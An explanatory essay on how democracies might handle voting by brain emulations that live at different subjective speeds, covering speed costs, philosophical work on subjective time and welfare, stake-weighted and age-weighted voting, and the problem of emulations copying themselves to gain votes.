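# Voting and representation for citizens who live at different speeds

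## What does it mean for citizens to live at different speeds?

Citizens would live at different speeds if some of them experienced much more time than others between one election and the next. This could happen if engineers learned to copy human brains into software, which nobody has yet done, and the copies became citizens. A copy might think much faster or slower than the person it came from, depending on the computer running it. Voters in existing democracies all age at the same rate, so a four-year term lasts four years for each of them, and nobody writing a constitution has had to specify whose years count. How citizens at different speeds should vote is a problem in democratic theory that few authors have written about directly, so much of the reasoning has to come from older arguments about what votes are for.

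### Emulations and their speed

An emulation is a working software copy of a particular human brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) follows Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008) in distinguishing emulation from simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as the brain it models, by whatever means, while an emulation gives them through the same internal causes. The report uses the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory or say that it had none.

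The term "digital mind" covers any mind that runs on a computer, whether an emulation or an artificial intelligence with no human original. The difference matters a good deal for politics, because the emulation of a voter would remember having voted, would hold that person's opinions for the same reasons, and could fairly ask why being copied should end its right to vote.

A mind's speed factor is the number of years it experiences per calendar year. For a biological human it is 1. For an emulation it depends on how fast the computer runs the brain model. Programs that model brains usually update every neuron and synapse once per 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, as Zanichelli and colleagues explain, so one second of experience takes 10,000 rounds of updates. A computer that completes 10,000 rounds per calendar second gives the emulation a speed factor of 1. With the same model, a computer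 that completes ten million rounds per second gives it a speed factor of 1,000, and one that completes only 100 runs it at a hundredth of human speed.

Subjective time is the time a mind experiences, and it equals calendar time multiplied by the speed factor. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed that waits five seconds for a human to finish a sentence experiences a wait of about 83 subjective minutes. It has far more time to think than the human does, though a subjective hour of its thought is worth no more than an hour of the original person's.

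A fast citizen has a speed factor well above that of other citizens, and a slow citizen has one well below. The terms are relative, so biological humans are slow citizens when compared with fast emulations, even though the humans themselves have not changed.

### What speed would cost

Speed depends on hardware, so it costs money. The economist Robin Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, estimates that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, probably from at least a million times slower than human speed to at least a million times faster. An emulation running a million times faster would live a year in 32 seconds, and one running a million times slower would take eleven and a half days to experience one second.

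Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, think it likely that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than humans, and perhaps millions, given enough hardware. They point out that computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, and that electronic signals can travel faster than nerve signals. This is good evidence that digital minds could think faster than humans, but weaker evidence of how much faster, because a computer needs many clock ticks to work out what one neuron does next. Shulman and Bostrom expect the price of running a mind to rise nearly in proportion to its speed at low speeds, and more steeply as speeds approach the limits of technology. They cite Hanson for the near-proportional part, so the two sources provide only one independent estimate of it.

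Present hardware is far from any of this. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a simulation by Lu and colleagues that used about 14,000 graphics processors to run a model of 86 billion neurons, roughly as many as a human brain has. It ran between 65 and 119 times slower than real time, a speed factor of about 0.01. The model also didn't reproduce any particular person's brain, since it used simple neurons and its wiring came from coarse scans that cannot show individual connections.

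According to the same survey of the field, memory and the links between chips now limit large brain models more than raw processing power does. If that remains true, extra processors will at some point sit idle without adding speed, and cost will no longer be proportional to speed. Hanson assumes hardware specialised for emulation, which might avoid the problem. It is hard to be confident either way when estimates of the computing power needed to run a human emulation at ordinary speed range from 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second.

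If cost is even roughly proportional to speed, citizens could choose their speed according to budget and taste. Hanson expects emulations to change speed by changing hardware. In his forecast, managers and programmers run fast, retirees can run very slowly because slow retirement is cheap, and leisure usually runs faster than work. A citizen's speed on polling day might therefore differ from their speed a month earlier, and somebody might even pay for the change because of the election. The same money could also buy copies, since hardware that runs one emulation at 1,000 times human speed could run about 1,000 copies of it at human speed. This is a problem for any rule based on the number of citizens.

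### What exists in 2026

There are no emulated citizens, or even emulated mice. When Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed the field in 2025, nobody had recorded the activity of a whole brain neuron by neuron in any species, and the largest piece of human brain with its synapses mapped was about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. A short companion document, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), names the lack of experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware. The news since then has been about fruit flies. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems claimed to have connected an emulated fly brain of over 125,000 neurons to a simulated body, and announced plans for a mouse within two years. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, however, the company had not released the part that was new. Троицкий вариант — Наука's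 *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) points out that the brain map behind the demonstration shows only which neurons touch and at how many points; everything else is a prediction from another model or a single value for the whole brain. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported a newer map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons, which hobbyists soon had "playing" video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* suggests that a human brain is a few decades away. Max Schons gives a similar estimate in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, but he and an Allen Institute scientist both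 worked on the 2025 review, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from unconnected sources.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey on a wider question, whether any computer system will have subjective experience and at least roughly a human's capacity to be well or badly off. The 67 participants, surveyed in February and March 2025, were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 people from AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. The median probability that such a system would exist was 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. The median probability that one would ever exist was 73%.

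Participants rated brain simulations the most likely to be capable of experience in principle, with a median of 88%, compared with 70% for machine learning systems. But the median probability that the first digital mind would be a brain simulation was only 15%, compared with 50% for a machine learning system. We can infer little from these estimates about when a human emulation might seek the vote, because the brain simulation category includes animal brains and the question concerned only the first digital mind. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. A conscious machine learning system would also have a speed, but emulations are a clearer case for thinking about votes because nobody doubts that the human originals deserved one.

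### One electorate, two clocks

An election lets citizens choose who governs them and remove a government without violence. It also makes the result legitimate. People who voted against the winner have a reason to obey, because they had the same say as everyone else and will get another chance.

All of this depends on time, which is easy to overlook while everybody lives at one speed. Voters need time to find out what the candidates propose. The power to remove a government does little good if the next election comes after the damage is past repair. And losers can be expected to be patient only if the wait for their next chance is reasonable as they experience it. The obvious starting rule is the equal vote, which gives each citizen one vote whatever their speed. Democracies already use this rule, but they adopted it for people whose speed factor was always 1.

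Suppose a state has 1,000,000 biological humans and 10,000 emulations, and every emulation runs at 1,000 times human speed. Hanson forecasts an economy in which that speed is typical. The rest of the example is invented, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Calendar time | Subjective time for the emulations |
|---|---|
| 1 second | about 17 minutes |
| 1 minute | about 17 hours |
| 1 hour | about 42 days |
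| 1 day | about 2.7 years |
| 1 year | 1,000 years |
| A four-year term | 4,000 years |

While the humans sleep for eight hours, the emulations live through eleven months. If a minister promises an answer by tomorrow, the emulations could wait almost three years for it.

Probably no emulation would remain able to work throughout a 4,000-year term. Hanson expects minds to grow inflexible with experience and to retire within a few subjective centuries, when they can no longer compete with younger ones. At this speed, three subjective centuries last about 110 calendar days. Whole careers would begin and end between two elections, and some emulations might never work under a government they had helped choose.

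The emulations are about 1% of the citizens, but they account for about 91% of the time lived in the state. In one calendar year, the humans live a total of one million years and the emulations live ten million. A constitution could base representation on either percentage or on neither.

There are three main options for representing citizens who live at different speeds. Equal votes would keep one ballot per citizen and give the emulations about 1% of the total. Speed-weighted votes would count in proportion to each voter's speed factor and give the emulations about 91%. Hanson considers this feasible, though it would require intrusive monitoring. Separate jurisdictions would group citizens of similar speeds into political units that hold their own elections and settle any shared matters with one another.

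## Does a faster life give a stronger claim to a vote?

In the 2013 thread *Ideas wanted* on the forum LessWrong, someone at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked how democracy might work among emulations. One reader asked whether an emulation running at 10 times human speed should get 10 times the voting power, since it would experience a government's four-year term as 40 years. Another replied that if emulations can buy speed, this roughly means more power for rich people. A third thought one vote each was already a poor rule, because policies burden some people more than others, but worried that careless departures from it would lead to corruption.

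The question about tenfold votes combines the claim that a fast citizen has more at stake in an election with the claim that a citizen with more at stake should have more votes. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other. The first depends on what makes a life go well or badly, and the second depends on what voting is for.

### Would a fast citizen have more at stake?

Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, propose that when the length of an experience matters morally in itself, its subjective length counts. Tomasik (2011), in *Sentience and clock speed*, quotes their example of an emulation that runs a thousand times faster than the original brain and, through a camera, sees the physical world slowed by the same factor.

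If the principle is right, four years of bad government count as 40 for a citizen who lives at 10 times human speed. Many people find this obvious. The bioethics master's thesis *The Subject in Subjective Time* defends the principle but criticizes its supporters for mostly asserting it without arguing for it.

In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen questions whether a pain that feels longer is worse for that reason alone, when its intensity and its length on the clock stay the same. Someone who has been in pain for six minutes but believes it was five is no better off for the mistake. So if subjective duration matters, it must involve a difference in the experience itself, not just in beliefs about how long it lasted. Mogensen examines two theories of what that difference could be.

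People in life-threatening accidents often report that time slowed down. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour said that the few seconds before the car stopped seemed like five minutes. The philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips explain this by saying that thoughts speed up in an emergency, which makes outside events seem slow by comparison. Mogensen finds this plausible as an account of how time feels, but he sees no reason why a pain should be worse merely because the sufferer is thinking faster. Faster thinking might make someone dwell on the pain and feel it more sharply, but that would be a change in the pain's intensity.

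The other theory, which Mogensen takes from Carla Merino-Rajme, is that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that an event feels longer when it takes up more of them. Even in steady light, people watching a spinning disc can see it turn backwards, as wheels do in films, which suggests that human vision may take samples rather than record continuously. Mogensen objects that counting frames gives absurd results for a mind whose experience is continuous. If each unbroken stretch counts as one frame, eight hours of pain are no worse for that mind than one second.

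Pain might still be worse for a faster mind if experience switches off between frames and a faster mind has shorter gaps. Pain would then fill more of the clock time, which is surely worse. Mogensen shows that this effect is limited. If each burst of experience lasts *x* milliseconds and each gap lasts *y*, closing the gaps completely multiplies the pain by 1 + *y*/*x*. For someone whose experience is on half the time, the pain would at most double. Closing the gaps could make a pain a thousand times worse only if ordinary human experience were off for 99.9% of waking life. And the extra badness would come from more clock time spent in pain, so it wouldn't support the principle anyway.

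Many people get their confidence from a thought experiment about replaying a life. Sensors record everything in a woman's nervous system from birth to death, and engineers later rerun the recording on computers at different speeds. One run takes less than an hour and another takes decades. The computations are the same in each run, so if software can be conscious, the experiences are the same too, and no copy of the woman could tell which run she was in. It seems to follow that all the runs go equally well for her.

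Mogensen answers that "no copy could tell" depends on which moments we compare. If we compare moments at the same clock time, the runs are very different. If we compare moments at the same subjective time, we have assumed the answer. We also can't accept just any one-to-one matching of moments. A perfectly uniform pain lasting one second can be matched with an identical pain lasting two seconds, by pairing each moment *t* in the shorter pain with the moment 2*t* in the longer one. The sufferer could never tell the paired moments apart, but the two-second pain is clearly worse. Mogensen is also not persuaded by the fact that each run performs the same computation. The standard mathematical model of a computer lists the steps but not how long each one takes, so it is bound to make time look irrelevant.

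### Replies to Mogensen

A reader of the 2023 working paper version of *Welfare and Felt Duration* tried to defend the thought experiment by leaving out computers. Suppose that two identical brains go through the same physical events, but one does so in half the time. The reader thought that any plausible theory should imply the same total of pleasure and pain in both. Mogensen replied that he had never tried to prove otherwise, and had only shown that one popular argument for that conclusion fails. He hasn't shown that clock time is the right measure, and in the working paper he gives some credence to the idea that neither clock time nor felt duration has any fundamental importance.

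Another reply, specific to emulations, comes from a commenter on *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Mogensen's summary of his paper for a general audience. The commenter pointed out that lowering a processor's clock speed lengthens the pauses between signals but doesn't slow the signals themselves. If nothing is experienced during a pause, a longer pause should add no more suffering than an hour under anaesthetic. A fast emulation would then have more experience in each calendar hour than a slow one, rather than just feeling that time was dragging. This seems right when the extra speed comes from shorter pauses. The answer is less clear when the signals themselves travel faster, or when we compare an emulation with a biological brain.

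*The Subject in Subjective Time* also argues that subjective time is at least real. If all of a person's mental processes slowed down but their experience did not, they would experience a conversation before it took place, which is absurd. The thesis then argues that welfare matters because it matters to somebody, so we should ask how much is happening to that person rather than treat welfare as a quantity that fills stretches of time. On this view, subjective time is the better measure of how much is happening. This explains why speed could matter when mere beliefs about time don't, although the thesis leaves several difficulties unresolved.

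The researcher Jason Schukraft, writing about animals, has argued that because we care how painful an electric shock feels rather than how strong the current was, we should also care how long the pain feels rather than how long it lasts. Mogensen thinks the correct parallel is that we should care how long a burning sensation lasts rather than how long the hand was on the stove, but a clock can measure both.

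In 2020 Schukraft estimated a 70% probability that animals differ in their rate of experience in morally relevant ways. Mogensen prefers 10–30%, though he says this figure isn't very stable. He accepts that rates differ but doubts that the differences matter morally, so he would give significantly less weight to the welfare of fast digital minds than others have. These estimates are too far apart for either to be the basis of a constitution.

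Elections, however, affect more than pain. Suppose a government bars emulations from practising medicine for a year. An emulation that would have worked at 1,000 times human speed loses 1,000 years of patients, research and earnings. We can count these losses without a theory of how time feels, so even if Mogensen's argument succeeds, it doesn't show that speed is irrelevant to political stakes.

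What people want from politics may depend much less on their speed. The reader who proposed the two brains also imagined two people with the same preferences, such as to marry, to have children and for the world to have less suffering. They live nearly identical lives over the same calendar years, but one has twice the subjective rate of experience. It is hard to see why the faster person's preferences should count double. Bostrom (2006) took a different view in *Desire, time and ethical weight*, arguing that a desire gains moral weight the longer it lasts in subjective time. Even so, a fast citizen and a slow one who both want clean rivers would largely agree about what they stood to gain from an election.

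### Losses that grow with speed and losses that don't

The four decisions below are invented examples. In each one, the fast citizen runs at 1,000 times human speed for as long as the decision applies.

| Decision | Loss at speed factor 1 | Loss at speed factor 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A one-year ban on the citizen's occupation | 1 subjective year of work | 1,000 subjective years of work |
| A 30-day wait for a permit | 30 subjective days | about 82 subjective years |
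| A one-off levy of $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Execution or deletion with 50 subjective years left | 50 subjective years | 50 subjective years |

The ban and the wait are worse for the fast citizen because they take up calendar time, and it experiences more in the same calendar time. The levy is a fixed sum. If the cost of running an emulation is proportional to its speed, as Hanson estimates, $1,000 buys the same amount of subjective time at any speed, so the levy takes no more life from the fast citizen than from a slow one. Execution takes all the life the victim has left, and that amount doesn't depend on how fast the victim would have lived it.

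A citizen's total stake in a policy is then roughly

*stake = F + r × s × t*

where *F* is the loss that doesn't depend on speed, *r* is the loss per subjective year, *s* is the speed factor and *t* is the number of calendar years for which the policy applies. Ten times the speed means ten times the stake only if *F* is zero. Suppose *F* is 10 units and a biological human loses 1 further unit by living under the policy. The human's stake is 11. An emulation at 10 times human speed has a stake of 20, which is less than double.

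Real elections involve all of these losses at once. A new government may change taxes, courts, licensing, inheritance and the criminal law, and voters don't know how much it will change each one. Even if we accepted subjective time as the right measure, we couldn't work out a citizen's stake in an election from their speed factor.

An emulation could also avoid some of the losses by slowing down or pausing. It need not experience 82 years of waiting for a permit if it does so until the permit arrives. It could pause through the one-year ban and lose no subjective time. But if other emulations kept running at 1,000 times human speed, it would resume work among colleagues who had gained 1,000 years of experience. So pausing reduces the losses from delay without removing them, and it helps most the citizens who don't need to keep up with anyone.

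### When speed shortens exposure

The formula assumes that the citizen lives through the whole period. Suppose instead that every emulation has a lifespan of 100 subjective years and runs at a constant speed. At a speed factor of 1,000, those 100 years take 36.5 calendar days. If an election is about policy that begins next year, an emulation that starts its life on polling day will die before the policy takes effect.

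The table shows such an emulation at several speeds, with a four-year government taking office on the day its life begins.

| Speed factor | Calendar time alive | Subjective years under the government |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 years | 4 |
| 10 | 10 years | 40 |
| 25 | 4 years | 100 |
| 100 | 1 year | 100 |
| 1,000 | 36.5 days | 100 |

Up to a speed factor of 25, a faster emulation lives more subjective years under the government. Above that, it spends its whole life under the government, and extra speed only makes it leave sooner. An emulation at 1,000 times human speed therefore has only 25 times a biological human's subjective exposure to this government.

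If a law lasts indefinitely, a citizen's speed does not affect how much subjective time they spend under it. Each citizen lives under the law for the rest of their subjective life, which is perhaps 60 years for a young human and 100 for a new emulation. Speed gives a citizen more subjective exposure only when exposure is measured over a short period, and the difference is largest for policies that apply immediately and end soon.

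We shouldn't make too much of the reversal, for two reasons. First, the 100-year lifespan is only an assumption, since software doesn't age as a body does. An emulation that had worked for a calendar month might also retire, as in Hanson's forecast, and spend the next hundred years as a slow pensioner. It would have a large stake in next year's policy, and we couldn't infer that from its speed on polling day. Second, an emulation may care what happens after it is gone, particularly to its copies or to people it worked with. Philosophers disagree about whether events after someone's death can harm that person. If they can, an emulation with a short calendar life could still have a stake in the distant future.

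### Does a larger stake earn a larger vote?

Democratic theorists disagree about who should have a say in a decision, and there are two leading answers. Under the all-affected principle, which Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) helped to make prominent, anyone whose interests the decision affects should have a say. Under the all-subjected principle, anyone the decision binds should have one. Bengtson and Albertsen (2023), in *The Voting Rights of Senior Citizens*, use two examples to show how the principles differ. Pollution from a neighbouring state affects people who aren't subject to that state's laws, and someone without a car is subject to parking rules that hardly affect them.

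Neither principle, as stated, sets how large each person's say should be. Angell (2024), in *Should We Increase Young People's Voting Power?*, argues that both make more sense if the say is proportional. If being affected earns someone a vote, it would be odd to give no vote to a person who is unaffected, but the same full vote to a person who is barely affected and a person whose whole life depends on the result. He imagines friends choosing a film when one of them has nightmares for days after romantic comedies. Most people would probably let her preference count for more.

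Angell draws on Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey, who defended a proportionality principle in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), which holds that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stakes in it. Their first reason is respect. Equal power seems respectful when stakes are roughly equal, but when stakes are very unequal it is disrespectful, because it lets people who hardly care about the outcome overrule people whose lives it will shape. Their second reason is autonomy, or control over one's own life. If everyone has equal power over everything, each person has very little power over the matters closest to them. Proportional power gives everyone more control over those matters.

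A version of the autonomy argument can be made under the all-subjected principle. Bengtson and Albertsen observe that five years of slavery threaten a person's self-government more than one year does, so people who will live under a state's laws for longer have a stronger claim to a vote. This seems to favour a fast citizen, who lives through 1,000 years of subjection in one calendar year, if subjection is measured in experienced time. Angell, Bengtson and Albertsen are writing about biological humans, so they don't need to say whether to measure it that way or in calendar time.

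Under the proportionality principle, an emulation's voting weight depends heavily on whether exposure is measured in calendar or subjective time. The emulation that lives 100 subjective years in 36.5 calendar days is present for one fortieth of a four-year term, so in calendar time it would get one fortieth of the vote of a human who lives through the whole term. In subjective time it has 25 times the human's exposure, so it would get 25 votes. These answers differ by a factor of 1,000, so the principle needs a settled view on which measure of time counts.

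### Lessons from age-weighted voting

Nobody has tried weighting votes by speed, but philosophers have debated whether to weight them by age. The debate became livelier after the United Kingdom's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, when older voters tended to prefer leaving and younger voters, who would live with the result for longer, staying.

The philosopher William MacAskill has floated a scheme that would give voters aged 18 to 27 six times the weight of those aged 68 and over. The weight falls by one for each ten years of age in between, so people aged 28 to 37 count five times. In the United States, this would lower the age of the effective median voter, the one with half of the total voting weight on either side, from 55 to 40, but no age group would have sole control. MacAskill hoped the scheme would encourage governments to plan further ahead, but said it needed much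 more investigation before he would endorse it.

Angell starts from the best-known argument that citizens already have equal stakes. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano describes modern citizens as living in a common world, where policies on health, schools, roads and money are so entangled that everyone has roughly the same amount at stake overall. Angell accepts that these policies are entangled but denies that this makes stakes equal. Voters who will die before the next election are exposed to less of what the new parliament does. Stakes also differ among voters who survive, because today's laws limit what later parliaments can do, and a 20-year-old will live with the consequences of this election for much longer than a 70-year-old. Angell therefore treats exposure time as a reasonable but imperfect proxy for stakes.

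His criticism of Christiano also applies to differences in speed. If a common world gives equal stakes only to people of the same age and life expectancy, it can hardly give equal stakes to a human and an emulation that lives a whole life in five weeks. The two may also have much less of a world in common, which is a reason to ask whether they belong in one electorate.

MacAskill's reason for weighting votes doesn't carry over so well. He would give more weight to people with many calendar years ahead, because they have a motive to care about the distant future. In a state with fast emulations, those people might well be the slow citizens. A 20-year-old human may have 60 calendar years left, while the fast emulation in the example has 36.5 days. Anyone who wants age-weighted votes to lengthen political time horizons should be wary of giving fast citizens extra votes, unless fast emulations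 are expected to slow down later or to care a great deal about their successors.

However, Andrei Poama and Alexandru Volacu, whom Bengtson and Albertsen quote, suggest that older citizens might deserve more votes in some elections because they have fewer chances left to undo a bad result. Bengtson and Albertsen reply that this ignores the many elections in which older people have already voted. Their reply is much weaker against a fast emulation. If elections come every four years and the emulation lives for 36.5 days, it has about a one in 40 chance of being alive for one, and it would have no earlier or later election to vote in.

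Angell would probably not give a faster-living citizen's vote extra weight just because a parliamentary term is that citizen's last. He compares a voter who dies at the end of a four-year term with one who dies four weeks later, after voting in another election. The term has affected both men for its full four years, so it would be strange to give the first man extra weight because it was his last. Angell cares about how much of the government's work a person lives with, and for citizens who live at different speeds, that depends on which clock we use.

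Supporters of age-weighting can also say that it treats everyone equally over a whole life, since each person has more power when young and less when old. Angell illustrates this with Art and Bart, two men born at the same time who each have 100 units of voting power to spread over their lives. Art lives through five elections and Bart through four. Their power in any one election differs, but each has 100 units in total. Both can also have their largest share early on, when they have the most at stake.

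Equalizing total voting weight over a lifetime produces strange results when some citizens are very fast. A human who votes from the age of 18 to 78 votes in about 15 elections. A fast emulation that sees only one election would need 15 times the human's weight in it to reach the same total. The 39 out of 40 emulations that see no election would have a total of zero under any set of weights. Age-weighting can balance power over a lifetime only because human lives are long compared with the time between elections.

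### Equal votes as a sign of equal status

Some philosophers reject the link between stakes and votes. They value democracy because it lets people live together as equals, with nobody subordinate. Niko Kolodny, as Bengtson and Albertsen quote him, holds that "if a procedure gives anyone a say, it should give everyone an equal say". Elizabeth Anderson likewise thinks each citizen is entitled to the same number of votes. Kolodny places particular weight on political decisions because people usually can't escape them at will, the state backs them with force, and no higher authority can overturn them. If some people have more control over such decisions, everyone else is close to being ruled by them.

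On this view, a fast citizen's larger stake does not strengthen their claim to a vote. Parents of sick children have more at stake in health policy than other people, but they still get one vote each. They can campaign, organise and explain their needs, and hope that other voters will take those needs seriously.

In earlier work that he and Albertsen discuss, Bengtson answers that unequal votes need not mean unequal status. Giving the only chocolate bar to a diabetic child with low blood sugar rather than to a healthy child doesn't rank one child above the other. Whether unequal treatment implies unequal status depends on the reason for it. A society that gave white citizens extra votes because it thought them superior would treat others as inferiors, but a society that gave extra votes to those with more at stake would not.

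The argument is a good one for age, but part of it depends on the fact that people grow older. Bengtson says young people have no reason to look down on older citizens with lighter votes, since they can expect to be in the same position one day. A biological human can't expect to become fast, short of being copied into software. If the weights went by calendar exposure, so that fast emulations had the lighter votes, few emulations would expect to end up in their human neighbours' position. A weight based on speed would therefore divide citizens into two groups with little movement between them. It would look much more like the older practice of giving some classes of people more votes than others, even if its defenders sincerely justified it by stakes.

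The size of the weights matters for the same reason. MacAskill's heaviest vote counts six times as much as his lightest. A vote proportional to speed could count a thousand times as much as a neighbour's, and it would be hard to persuade the neighbour that this didn't affect their standing. Age has another advantage, because nobody can buy a later birth date, whereas a citizen with enough money could buy speed.

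Kolodny allows an exception that does not depend on stakes, in which a group whose equal standing is under threat elsewhere in society might justifiably have greater influence for a time, as a remedy. Bengtson and Albertsen apply this to older people, who might deserve heavier votes in a society that treated them as inferiors. It could also apply to either group in a population with mixed speeds. Emulations might need the extra influence if humans still regarded them as property, and humans might need it if emulations came to dominate the economy and treated them as obsolete. In both cases, the claim would be based on mistreatment and would last only as long as the mistreatment continued.

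The best case for giving faster citizens extra votes is much narrower than the LessWrong question implies. Angell thinks that friends planning an evening should vote separately on the film and the food, with different voters for each and more weight for anyone with a special reason to care. Similarly, a state might give faster emulations more votes in a referendum on how long its courts can take to hear an emulation's case. Nearly everything at stake would be waiting time, which grows with speed, and the emulations would live through the delays themselves. The same weights would suit a general election poorly, because it settles thousands of other questions on which a fast citizen has no more to lose than anyone else.

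## What happens if every citizen has one vote?

Under the equal vote, the 10,000 emulations in the example state would cast about 1% of the votes, although they account for about 91% of the time lived there. That may look unfair to them, but the rule has practical advantages that don't depend on any theory of equality. An election official only needs to know that a voter is a citizen and hasn't already voted. Nobody has to measure how fast the voter's mind runs, decide whether subjective time matters morally or estimate what the voter stands to lose. Emulations also can't gain extra votes by paying to run faster.

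Weighted votes would also give each group a reason to argue for weights that favor it. In the interview *Jeff Sebo on digital minds*, Luisa Rodriguez asks the philosopher Jeff Sebo how a democracy could include AI systems and insects as well as people. Sebo says that we are right to count every human as one and no more than one. He worries that if a mixed community gave less weight to beings that seemed less likely to matter, humans might rate humans above AI systems while AI systems did the reverse. Humans and fast emulations could have the same disagreement over how to measure time, with humans preferring calendar years and emulations preferring subjective years.

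Some organisations already weight votes. The online book Plurality gives the examples of companies, where each share carries a vote, and federal bodies that take account of population. One vote per share works partly because shareholders can't issue themselves new shares. One vote per person has worked for a similar reason. A new voter takes nine months of pregnancy and about 18 years of upbringing, and may not support the same party as their parents.

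### Turning speed into votes

Emulations would remove this safeguard, because each fast one could instead run as 1,000 copies at human speed. If the copies are citizens, each has a vote. In the table below, the emulations in the example state use a fixed total amount of hardware, and the million humans do nothing.

| How the emulations use their hardware | Number of emulations | Share of the vote |
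|---|---|---|
| They stay at 1,000 times human speed | 10,000 | about 1% |
| They split into copies at human speed | 10 million | about 91% |
| They split into copies at a thousandth of human speed | 10 billion | 99.99% |

The 91% matches the emulations' share of the time lived in the state, because splitting into human-speed copies creates one voter for each subjective year that the emulations live per calendar year. Splitting into slower copies would raise their share well above 91%. A single fast emulation could split into a million copies running at a thousandth of human speed, as many as there are humans.

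The table relies on Hanson's estimate that the cost of running a copy is proportional to its speed. The estimate might fail at low speeds, since a slow copy needs as much memory as a fast one. But slow copies could take turns on a processor, with the waiting copies kept in cheaper storage.

A copy running at a thousandth of human speed would experience a four-year term as about 35 hours, which leaves little time to follow politics. It would experience a 15-hour polling day as 54 seconds, which is enough to cast a ballot if the copy remembers deciding how to vote before the split.

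The copies also don't need to exist for long. A fast emulation could split on the morning of the election, pause the extra copies that night and return to full speed. It would give up about 1.7 of the 4,000 subjective years of fast thinking it would otherwise have in the term.

Voting by copies differs from ordinary electoral fraud, in which someone votes in the name of a person who is dead or never existed. Every copy exists, remembers being a citizen and will live under the winner's laws if it keeps running. An official who turned the copies away would need grounds for denying that they were citizens, and the one-vote rule doesn't provide any.

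Hanson concludes that "One em one vote works badly", where "em" is his word for an emulation. In the economy he forecasts, emulations multiply even when nobody is trying to win an election. Employers train one worker and make many copies, usually copying whole teams together. Temporary copies, which Hanson calls spurs, do most of the work. They start when a workday begins and end or retire by its close, and many of their tasks take about a subjective hour. At 1,000 times human speed, that hour lasts 3.6 seconds. The size of the electorate would therefore depend on the second at which officials closed the roll.

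Hanson also expects most wages to go to about 1,000 clans, each consisting of all the copies of one human. Members trust their clan more than people today trust their families, and clans act together in politics. If they vote together, the result of an equal-vote election would depend mostly on clan size, and a clan could win by adding members rather than persuading anyone. If votes were weighted by speed, a clan would gain nothing by splitting a member into slower copies, because the copies' speeds would add up to the original's.

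### What Shulman and Bostrom say about voting

Shulman and Bostrom argue that if digital minds multiplied until they were an enormous supermajority of the population, democratic principles would entitle them to political control, and so to control over welfare payments and the system of property rights. They present this as a serious conflict among principles that most people accept, including political equality and the freedom to reproduce.

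In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative claims for discussion, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) write that once it is possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, "we must either modify one ...". The claim covers both citizens who copy themselves and political parties that might order new minds that already agree with them.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who could duplicate themselves might have to share their voting power with their duplicates. They give this as an example of a constitutional change that would stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones".

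Both works also discuss speed, but in relation to how much a mind experiences and how much it gains from a longer life, which they measure in subjective time. Neither proposes giving a faster mind a vote that counts for more.

### Limits on copying

A state could keep the equal vote by regulating the creation of minds. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a biochemical reactor. They expect societies would then limit reproduction, because otherwise a few irresponsible parents could bankrupt any welfare system. Parents might have to post a bond to cover each child's needs, or apply for one of a fixed number of permits. A state could impose similar rules on creating emulations.

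Limits on copying would be difficult to enforce. A participant in *Ideas wanted* compared them to copyright, which is already a huge artificial restriction on the spread of software. They predicted that either most of the population would be unlicensed copies with no vote, or the government would owe full rights to any copy that came into existence and would therefore brutally repress an illegal underworld of copies.

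Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would have to govern what happens on any hardware that can house digital minds, which would include monitoring private computers. To protect privacy, they suggest that the inspector could be a digital mind that reports whether it found a crime and then discards its memories of the inspection. This might make the monitoring tolerable, but the state would still need access to every sufficiently powerful computer.

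It would also have to decide what to do with illegal copies. Someone in the LessWrong thread proposed giving an illegal copy its maker's property and legal rights, which would discourage people from making one. Another participant asked what would happen if the maker had produced 100 copies before being stopped. Each copy would then get a hundredth of the maker's property, which might be too little to survive on.

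Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the state might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, to reduce the incentive to make them. This seems to punish the copies for their maker's offence. But a copy of a willing lawbreaker would remember deciding to break the law, and Bostrom and Shulman think that closely related copies might share responsibility, much as a person today answers for what they did last year. This reasoning wouldn't apply to copies that a thief made from a stolen brain file, who would lose political power because of a crime committed against them.

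### Would we accept the rule for humans?

If the state changes the voting rule instead, it needs a way to tell a fair change from an excuse to keep emulations out of power. Shulman and Bostrom propose asking whether we could endorse the same rule for non-digital minds in similar circumstances. For copying, we would imagine that biological humans could produce adult duplicates of themselves, with the same memories, and ask what voting rule we would want then.

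They suggest that the answer might also have to satisfy two principles from Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Substrate non-discrimination holds that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status if they differ only in what they run on, such as neurons or silicon. Ontogeny non-discrimination holds that two such beings also have the same moral status if they differ only in how they came into existence.

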